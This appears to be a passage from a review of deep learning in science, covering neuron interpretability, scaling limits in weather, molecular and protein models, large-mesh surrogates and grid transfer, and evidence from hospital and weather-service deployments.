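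In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou applied this method to ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Many of the directions matched binding sites, structural motifs and other features that biologists had already catalogued, while far fewer individual neurons did. As with the linear probes in the orbit experiment, such a match does not show that the model uses the information. Showing that requires an intervention, such as switching the direction off. If a direction matches no catalogued feature, biologists would have to change the amino acids it marks and see what happens to the protein.

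Some researchers now think this second network may be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image classifier that provided much of the early evidence. The researchers who first studied it could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In a version with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, finds that most of what neurons do is sparse and that people can describe it concisely.

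Research at another company, Anthropic, suggests the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output, not only what activates it. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its output is consistent. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about one per cent of the time or less.

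All three studies concern images or language, where a person can recognise what a neuron responds to, such as a cat or a name. A neuron in a protein or weather model might respond just as consistently to something scientists have no word for.

Researchers disagree about whether a complete account of a large network is realistic. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how they work together. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while work on tools that translate internal activity into text was progressing well. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

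Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for judging methods by how well they perform on concrete tasks, and cites a case where a simple intervention on a model's activations worked better than more complex methods. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal on the grounds that researchers are still finding simpler circuits that describe networks faithfully.

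Tools that produce text explanations have the same weakness as earlier explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training, and the researchers confirmed their main findings with independent methods.

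## Do more data, larger models and finer grids close the gap?

Defenders of scale answer most failures of deep models in science by calling for more data, a larger network or a finer grid. These address separate limits, and raising one does not raise the others.

### Why data run short

Engineers usually have to make their own training data by running a solver. One detailed simulation often takes hours or even days, according to *Transolver-3* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026). If each run takes 12 hours, 200 runs take 100 days on one machine. A product with a different shape may need a new set of runs. Industrial surrogate models therefore train on tens to a few hundred simulations, according to Lee and colleagues, who built PhysicsBench.

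Weather forecasters have far more data, but they cannot produce more on demand. The ERA5 archive contains about 333,000 hourly states of the atmosphere for 1979 to 2016. Another year adds 8,760, less than three per cent, and consecutive hours are very similar. To expand the data faster, developers can only add other kinds of observation, as WeatherNext 3 did, or simulated weather.

### How to read a scaling curve

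Researchers often describe the effect of scale with a formula such as

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss on new data, N the number of weights and D the number of training examples. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls. L∞ is the irreducible error, which would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, for example because the measurements are noisy.

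Suppose that L = 0.1 + 1/√N + 1/√D, with N in millions of weights and D in thousands of examples.

| Weights | Examples | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.21 |
| 1 trillion | 100,000 | 0.1 + 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.12 |

Making the network a hundred times larger reduces the loss a lot, but doing so again barely reduces it further. A researcher who enlarged only the network would see the loss level off at 0.2 and might mistake this for the irreducible error, although half of it comes from a shortage of data.

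### Weather models that run out of weather

In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately plain transformer to measure how far scale alone can go. They trained versions with 0.7 to 457 million weights on ERA5. The loss followed a power law over a thousandfold range of training compute, up to 6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. With that much compute, a network with 204 million weights roughly matched GraphCast. The network trained in about six hours on 32 graphics processors, whereas GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips from a comparable generation. So far, these results are what Sutton would predict.

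They then used the curve to choose two larger networks, with 385 million and 1.24 billion weights, and gave them 5 and 37.5 times the largest earlier training budget. Both networks' losses levelled off above the predicted values. By then the networks had gone through the archive about 6 and 14 times, and the most likely explanation is that they had begun to memorise it. Stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising, narrowed the gap between the larger network's errors on training data and new data, but its loss remained above the prediction.

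Two runs are limited evidence, but the explanation fits the formula, in which a larger network cannot make up for missing data. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) points out that Subramanian and colleagues' scaling curves measure the error after a single six-hour step, before errors build up. However, their forecasts of up to ten days also improved with computation and then showed signs of levelling off.

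Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, compared five existing architectures. Ten times as much training data cut the loss of Aurora, a transformer, by a factor of up to 3.2, but cut the loss of SFNO, a type of neural operator, by only about 2.2. They conclude that, for a fixed computing budget, training on more data helps more than enlarging the network. But they count every example a network processes, including repeats, so the result shows the effect of longer training rather than of a larger set of weather data. Enlarging Pangu-Weather brought little benefit with 15 terabytes of training data and more with 30.

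Studies do not yet agree on details such as how deep or wide a network should be. Yu and colleagues got better results from wide, shallow networks, while Subramanian and colleagues, with larger computing budgets, found deeper ones preferable.

### Making molecular data go further

Interatomic potentials have not hit a similar limit. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted the formula above to their networks and found an irreducible error close to zero. This is plausible, because the training energies come from calculations rather than noisy measurements. When data were the limiting factor, β was 0.31 for the unconstrained network and 0.75 for the equivariant eSEN. Halving the loss would therefore take about nine times as much data for the unconstrained network and about 2.5 times as much for eSEN.

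They also trained on one per cent of their dataset for 100 passes. The unconstrained network overfitted and eventually fell behind its scaling curve, but adding randomly transformed copies of the molecules returned it to the curve. eSEN stayed on its curve. Chemists can add training examples this way because a rotated molecule is still a correct example, but forecasters can't do the same with a map of the Earth because the continents and poles have fixed positions.

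*A Graph Neural Network for the Era of Large Atomistic Models* (2025) reports that a potential called DPA3 also improved steadily as its size, data and computing budget grew. But scale cannot supply information that an architecture leaves out, as the potentials with a short cutoff showed. A larger model is also usually slower to run, as the review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) points out, and this matters when a simulation calls it millions of times.

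### Protein models that become too certain

A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in millions of natural proteins. Biologists use it to guess which mutations are harmful by comparing the probabilities it gives to the mutated and original amino acids. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why the largest models are often worse at this than smaller ones. In the ESM-2 family, the model with 650 million weights beats those with 3 and 15 billion. In the xTrimoPGLM family, the model with 3 billion beats those with 10 and 100 billion.

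An example with two protein positions shows the problem. Mutations at the first are harmful, and those at the second are mostly harmless. Each score below is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the mutant amino acid's probability to the original's, assuming the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 19 amino acids.

| Model | Probability of the original (harmful / harmless position) | Score of a mutation (harmful / harmless position) |
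|---|---|---|
| Too small | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0 / 0 |
| Medium | 0.95 / 0.20 | −5.9 / −1.6 |
| Too large | 0.99 / 0.99 | −7.5 / −7.5 |

The medium-sized model distinguishes the two positions, while the others give them equal scores. On PTEN, a well-studied human protein, scores from the ESM-2 version with 150 million weights had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects of mutations on cell growth. The correlations for the smallest and largest versions, with 8 million and 15 billion weights, were both below 0.3.

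Across 154 experiments, predictions were best when a model gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. At that level, ESM-2 models of all sizes predicted about equally well, so a model's certainty about the original amino acids seems to matter more than its size. Hou and colleagues found no such peak for smaller models trained on one protein family at a time.

The largest models were better at their training task, predicting natural proteins, so the loss kept falling with size while the predictions biologists wanted got worse. Size does help with other tasks. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* reports laboratory tests of artificial proteins from ProGen3, a family of models with up to 46 billion weights. The larger models produced viable proteins from a wider range of families and gained more from further training on laboratory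 measurements. Without such training, the versions with 1 and 3 billion weights are better than the largest at predicting the effects of mutations.

Other protein models have too little data to benefit from more weights. *ProteomeLM* describes a model that learns from all of an organism's proteins together. The model's loss improved as it grew to 112 million weights, but a version with 328 million did no better and sometimes did worse. The dataset had 160 million proteins, fewer than the larger version had weights, and changing the network's shape did not help. For antibodies, *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* found that larger models did not consistently predict drug-related properties better, and gained only marginally on heat stability and immune reactions.

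More data may still improve a model when adding parameters does not. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* trained models on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved as data was added, though not every year, and showed no sign of levelling off.

### A mesh with a hundred million cells

A solver for the air flow around a car may divide the space into more than 100 million cells. Full attention over these cells compares 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ pairs. At two bytes per pair, one table of the results takes up 20 petabytes, the combined memory of 250,000 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each.

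A program can avoid storing the whole table by computing it in pieces, but it still has to do all the arithmetic. If each pair of cells takes 512 operations and a processor performs 300 trillion per second, one attention layer takes nearly five hours. Even without attention, Zhou and colleagues calculate that storing 128 numbers for each cell takes about 51 gigabytes, and training requires keeping many such tables in memory.

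Transolver, an architecture that Zhou and colleagues build on, avoids the pairs by compressing the mesh:

1. For each cell, the network computes how strongly it belongs to each of, say, 100 groups, called slices.
2. It averages the cells in each slice, giving more weight to those that belong more strongly.
3. It applies attention to the 100 averages.
4. It sends the results back to the cells in the same proportions.

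Transolver groups mesh cells into slices, which takes 10¹⁰ numbers instead of 10¹⁶, but the original version could still handle only about 700,000 cells. Zhou and colleagues raised this to 2.9 million on one processor by reordering the calculation and splitting it into pieces. For larger meshes, they train on random subsets of roughly 100,000 to a million cells. To predict, the network computes the slices from the whole mesh and stores them, then calculates values for individual cells. This version handles more than 160 million cells, though they acknowledge that training on fewer points can introduce errors.

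Averaging also loses detail. If one cell at the edge of a wing mirror has a pressure of 100 and the 999 others in its slice have 0, the slice's average is 0.1. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *PGOT* that compressed models' errors concentrate near complicated boundaries. *Cluster Attention Neural Operators for Solving Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2026) tries to keep the detail by compressing only one side of the comparison, so groups of cells still receive information from every individual cell. *Physics Transformer* (2026) describes each region by several patterns instead of a single set of features.

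*Transolver is a Linear Transformer* (2025) found that removing attention between the slices improved Transolver's accuracy in most tests. This suggests that the accuracy comes mostly from averaging the points in each slice and sending the results back to the points, rather than from attention.

Local attention is another way to avoid comparing every pair of cells. In *PDE-Transformer* (2025), each patch of a simulation exchanges information only with others in a small window. If each of 100 million cells attends to 1,000 neighbours, there are 10¹¹ pairs, a hundred thousand times fewer than with full attention. This preserves fine detail, but each layer carries information only a short distance. If that distance is 10 points, crossing a grid 1,000 points wide takes 100 layers. In the string example, a load at any point moves the whole string at once, and *LLT* (2026) notes that boundaries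 and material interfaces can create similar long-range effects. It therefore combines a preference for nearby points with a form of global attention that requires less computation than full attention.

A model's efficiency on a small mesh is a poor guide to its efficiency on a large one. *CarBench* (2025) measured how much memory models need to train on car surfaces with 10,000 to 500,000 points. Some models that compare each point with its neighbours were competitive at 10,000 points but did not fit on an 80-gigabyte processor at 500,000. Transolver's memory use grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, so it kept its advantage.

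### Running a network on a finer grid

Engineers could avoid training on large meshes if a network trained on a coarse grid also worked on a fine one. Developers of neural operators have often claimed that their networks can do this. The Fourier neural operator (FNO), for example, splits its input into waves, multiplies the long ones by learned numbers and adds them together again. Because each learned number applies to a wave rather than a grid point, the same network runs on a grid of any size, but its output is not necessarily accurate.

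The trouble comes from aliasing, in which a short wave looks like a longer one because the grid has too few points. A grid with 16 points can represent waves of up to 8 cycles. A cosine wave with 13 cycles has the same values at those points as one with 3, because 16 − 13 = 3.

A network can itself create waves too fine for its grid. If one of its nonlinear steps squares a cosine wave with 6 cycles, the result contains a wave with 12 cycles, which a 16-point grid shows as 4 cycles. A network trained on that grid learns to work with the false wave. On a 32-point grid, the wave correctly appears with 12 cycles, so the next layer receives a different input even though the physical problem is the same.

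Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, tested FNOs on flow through a porous material, Burgers' equation and turbulent fluid flow. They separated two changes that usually come together:

- They kept the same waves in the data but changed the number of grid points. The networks then produced short waves that were in neither the training data nor the test data.
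- They kept the grid but changed which waves the data contained. The errors grew as the test data became less like the training data.

When both changed at once, the loss varied between grids tenfold for fluid flow, twofold for Burgers' equation and less for porous flow. In the fluid simulations, the false waves also built up with each time step.

They then tried two proposed remedies. Adding the physical equation to the loss made the predictions worse, and giving the equation more weight made them worse still. Networks restricted to a limited range of frequencies avoided aliasing, but they could not produce the fine detail that a finer grid is meant to capture.

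Training on a mixture of grids worked much better, and most of the examples could be coarse. If 70 per cent of the examples have 16 × 16 points and the rest are split equally between grids of 32 × 32, 64 × 64 and 128 × 128, the average example has about 2,330 points, a seventh as many as if all of them used the finest grid. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that networks trained on such mixtures remained competitive on all the grids. The engineer still has to run a few fine simulations.

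Theory explains why a coarse grid alone may not be enough. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, constructed a simple linear problem that a learner can solve perfectly on the training grid from one example. On a grid m times finer, the average squared error of any method is at least

(a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

where a is the smallest size the input values can have. With a = 1 and m = 4, this is 0.19, no matter how many coarse examples the method learns from. The reason is underspecification, since many solutions agree at the training points and differ in between.

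Their problem allows the output to jump arbitrarily between grid points, but many real quantities do not jump like this. If a temperature changes by at most 2 degrees per metre and the grid points are 10 centimetres apart, the temperature anywhere in between is within 0.1 degrees of its value at the nearest grid point. Subedi and Tewari prove that networks can transfer to finer grids if both the true and the predicted outputs are smooth enough. Solutions to many diffusion problems are smooth, so the claim about neural operators is reasonable for them. The claim is much less safe for shock waves or turbulence, where engineers have the most reason to want a finer grid.

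### How many uses pay for a surrogate

McGreivy and Hakim's break-even equation shows how often engineers must use a surrogate model before it repays the cost of building it. If the n training runs each take the same time t as the runs that the network will replace, the training itself takes time T, and the network is s times faster than the solver, the equation becomes

N = (n + T/t) / (1 − 1/s)

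With 200 solver runs of 12 hours each to generate the training data and 120 hours of training, the numerator is 210. If the network is 1,000 times faster than the solver, it makes up for this time after 211 uses. If it is only 10 times faster, it needs 234. Beyond a modest speed-up, the time spent generating training data therefore affects the break-even point far more than the speed of the network.

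The earlier fluid example needed far more uses (750,000), mainly because each training run took 512 times as long as the solver run the network replaced.

If the error comes mainly from a shortage of data and β is 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many examples. The 200 training runs become 800, and the break-even point rises to about 810 uses even if training takes no longer. Building the network is still worthwhile for an engineer who wants to search through thousands of car shapes, but running the solver is the better choice for comparing 100 designs.

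Developers of weather models can leave most of the cost of their data out of this calculation because ECMWF had already produced the ERA5 archive for other purposes. Engineers with a new product usually can't do this.

### Sharing the cost through pretraining

A pretrained physics model could let many users benefit from one set of training simulations. Its developers train it on simulations of many kinds of system, and each user fine-tunes it on a few simulations of their own. If fine-tuning took 20 simulations instead of 200, and the training time stayed the same, the break-even point in the example would fall from 211 uses to about 30.

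*PDE-Transformer* reports that its model is more accurate than earlier transformers for the same amount of computation. The model represents physical quantities such as pressure and velocity separately, which helped most when the researchers fine-tuned it on complex new tasks. But it works only on regular two-dimensional grids, so it cannot yet replace a solver for the air flow around a car. Zhou and colleagues note that other pretrained models, including MPP, DPOT and Poseidon, mostly work with fewer than a million cells, while industrial simulations can require 100 million.

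The National Academies warn that fine-tuning on scientific problems often takes a lot of computation and gives brittle results, which can get worse when the mesh changes. If a user has to run many new simulations for each mesh, pretraining saves much less computation than intended.

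## Deployment in hospitals and clinics

Medicine has the fullest public record of models used outside the place where they were built, partly because hospitals can compare predictions with patients' later outcomes. Even a model that recognises a disease well does little good in a clinic if the nurse cannot take a clear photograph, if the alarm threshold is wrong, or if the alarm sounds after a doctor has started treatment.

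### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression and its successor uses decision trees, so deep learning cannot be the cause of what went wrong.

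Epic developed its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of only 0.63.

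Part of the gap arises because Epic and the researchers measured different things. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the researchers calls imprecise in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers also ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model used antibiotics as an input, which is a form of data leakage because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The model's accuracy also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests.

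Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how it learns from a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and how each hospital trains it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, this time in line with Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

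| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Scores run from 0 to 100, and hospitals using the same model need widely different thresholds to catch 60 per cent of cases. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many patients whom a threshold of 14 catches.

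Even with the right threshold, most alarms are false because sepsis is rare. Of 1,000 patients in Michigan, about 41 develop sepsis. The model flags about 25 of them, but also about 160 of the other 959. It recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours reduces their number but does not make them more accurate.

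The new version also depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory returns blood counts. In the first hour its scores are unreliable without one, so Wong and colleagues excluded 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital. A faster laboratory would reduce the number of cases without a reliable score, with no change to the model.

For the cases it caught, the new version typically gave a warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. An early warning is useful if staff act on it, but the study did not test whether fewer patients died. The alarms may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not change after the model's introduction, so this effect was probably small. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations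 were still using the first version.

### X-ray networks that recognise the hospital

The sepsis model's first score was misleading mainly because of its labels and inputs. With chest X-rays, the mix of hospitals in the data can cause a network to learn the wrong cues and its developers to overestimate its accuracy. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) simulated a screening programme with 158,323 X-rays from three US sources. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

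The network scored 0.931 on the Mount Sinai and NIH images combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did no worse in Indiana than at either hospital. The combined score was high because the network got credit for telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and about 1 per cent of the NIH ones, so a program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861.

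Zech and colleagues tested whether this shortcut also does harm by choosing training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source.

| Pneumonia in training images (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC at the same two sources | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the development score rose, the score in Indiana fell. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each of its scores is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, but the growing gap between the columns is much too large to be due to chance.

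Cropping out the metal tokens that identify a hospital would not solve the problem, because other parts of the image also reveal its source. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the source, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

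A model that a hospital builds for its own use can also learn to rely on where an X-ray was taken. Another network identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department without an error in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use signs of the machine to predict pneumonia. Balancing disease rates across hospitals and machines in the training data stops such clues from helping to predict disease, as the first row of the table suggests, but developers have to know which machine took each image.

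### Pathology models across hospitals

Defenders of scale expect enough varied data to remove such shortcuts. Pathology foundation models are close to a test of this, because developers have trained some of them on more than a million stained slides. These models turn each image into a long list of numbers, which a hospital can use to train a small classifier for its own task. Images with similar tissue should get similar lists.

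de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, checked this for ten models. For every image they found the 50 others with the most similar lists, and calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

If 30 of an image's neighbours show the same cancer as the image and 40 come from the same hospital, its ratio is 0.75. A model's R is the same ratio, calculated from the totals for all images. Only one model, Virchow2, had an R above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using the lists from Phikon-v2 could name the hospital 99.3 per cent of the time but the cancer type only 83 per cent.

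Revealing the hospital is a fault in a list only if the classifier uses that information. De Jong and colleagues found that it contributed to wrong answers. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 confused breast and colon cancer, the closest of the misleading neighbours came from the same hospital as the image in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

A larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), found weaknesses in all 20 models it tested. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, one classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it had learned to associate the hospital with healthy samples. Larger models with more varied training data did better, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training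 data and robustness. Scale therefore seems to reduce the problem, but has not removed it. Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, a company that uses their benchmark to promote its own model.

Developers can also correct a model after training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made every tested model more robust. Most then scored near 0.9 on a revised index, where 1 means complete robustness, and separated tissue types almost as well as before.

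These indices describe a model's internal lists, not the diagnoses that patients depend on. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested diagnoses directly in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, using 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour. They trained classifiers on slides stained at one London hospital, then tested them on new slides from that hospital and on 813 slides from 74 institutions. All the slides went through the same make of scanner. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

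| Model | Home hospital | 74 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| ResNet-50, no pathology pretraining | 82.1% | 46.6% |

Pretraining on pathology slides helped, since ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy than any foundation model. Chai and colleagues then added 121 slides from other institutions to the 835 in the training set. This significantly improved four of the seven models they tested, including UNI-v2 and Path Foundation, but not TITAN or Virchow, which had lost the least accuracy. The outside slides came from different patients, so harder cases may explain part of the original drop.

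Changing the slide scanner can both worsen a classifier's ranking of slides and make its decision threshold unsuitable. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies how a laboratory preserved a piece of tissue. Its accuracy was 89 per cent at its home hospital, 81 per cent on slides from another scanner by the same manufacturer, and 56 and 50 per cent on scanners from two other manufacturers. On those two, its AUROC was 0.72, down from 0.94, so it still ranked the slides better than chance. A new threshold would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, but recovering the rest would require a better model because the ranking had also worsened.

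Other models have performed well in new settings. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* describes a network that outlines tumours. On one group of patients, the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones stayed between 82.9 and 84.6 per cent across five scanners. A model can even score higher elsewhere, perhaps because the cases are easier. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports changes in score at outside sites ranging from a gain of 0.15 for one tumour marker to a loss of 0.14 for another. A hospital therefore needs a test of the model on its intended task, even if the same underlying model has been tested on other tasks.

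### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also receive unusable images. Google developed a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Nurses in Thai clinics were to take the photographs and get a result without waiting for a specialist. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested such a network on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, but all of them were good enough to grade.

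Clinics cannot choose their photographs this way. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics using the system. Local conditions, including image quality and the way nurses had to work, affected both the system's performance and the nurses' routines.

Suppose a system is given one photograph from each of 100 patients, cannot grade 15 of them, and is right about 95 per cent of the rest. Only about 81 patients then get a correct result. The 15 ungraded photographs do not count as errors in an accuracy score, but a nurse has to retake them or refer the patients to a specialist, who may be far away. Making the network more accurate would help few of the 19 or so patients without a correct result. Most of them need better photographs or a network that can grade poor ones.

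The network itself seems to have performed well in the Thai programme. Between December 2018 and March 2020 it graded photographs of 7,651 patients in real time, while specialists checked every image. It was 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5 per cent of the patients to a specialist, in some cases because their images could not be graded.

### Recalls and missing tests

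In the United States, nearly all medical devices that use AI reach the market through a procedure that does not require a prospective test on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 such devices against the recall records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They found 182 recalls, which affected 60 devices (6.3 per cent). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43 per cent of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared in the same way.

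Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the figures. The link may also be weaker than this. Among 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, those with no information about clinical studies were recalled at about 1.4 times the rate of those with published studies, but the interval of 0.84 to 3.5 is consistent with no difference.

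Recalls are a poor measure of how often models fail in new hospitals. They include faults in the equipment around the model, such as physical hazards, and happen only after someone notices a problem. If a network gradually misses more tumours after a hospital buys a new scanner, the decline may go unnoticed. Lee and colleagues also relied on public summaries, so some devices they counted as untested may have had unpublished tests.

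### A randomised trial of breast screening

The best evidence that AI can help in routine care comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. The AI system sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

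The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last screening.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

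The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher). The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, a limit set in advance, and it met that target. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

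Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, but most of the additional cancers found at screening were not matched by a reduction in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The rates correspond to about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but to about 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference of only 11. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the additional cancers found with AI would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many there are of each.

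A test on stored mammograms could not have answered these questions. Its labels come mostly from cancers that somebody found, so a tumour that every radiologist missed may be labelled as healthy tissue. Following the women for two years revealed many such tumours. A test on stored images also cannot show whether radiologists trust the AI system too much or ignore it. The trial measured the whole procedure, including the threshold for a second reader and the radiologists' own decisions, and randomisation makes it unlikely that differences between the women explain the results.

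For the same reason, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the network and how much from the way the radiologists used it. The results might not hold in a hospital that has different X-ray machines or replaces a radiologist with the system.

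## Deployment in weather services, laboratories and engineering

Weather forecasting offers the best evidence of how deep models perform in daily use, because weather services find out within days whether a forecast was right and publish the results. Hospitals may wait years for outcomes, and laboratories and engineering firms publish much less.

### AI forecasts that start from a physics-based model

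ECMWF runs two versions of the AIFS alongside its physics-based model, the IFS. One makes a single forecast, and the other, introduced in July 2025, makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF upgraded both in May 2026 and runs them four times a day, forecasting up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that the AIFS ensemble beats the physics-based one on most medium-range scores and runs in less than a minute on one graphics processor.

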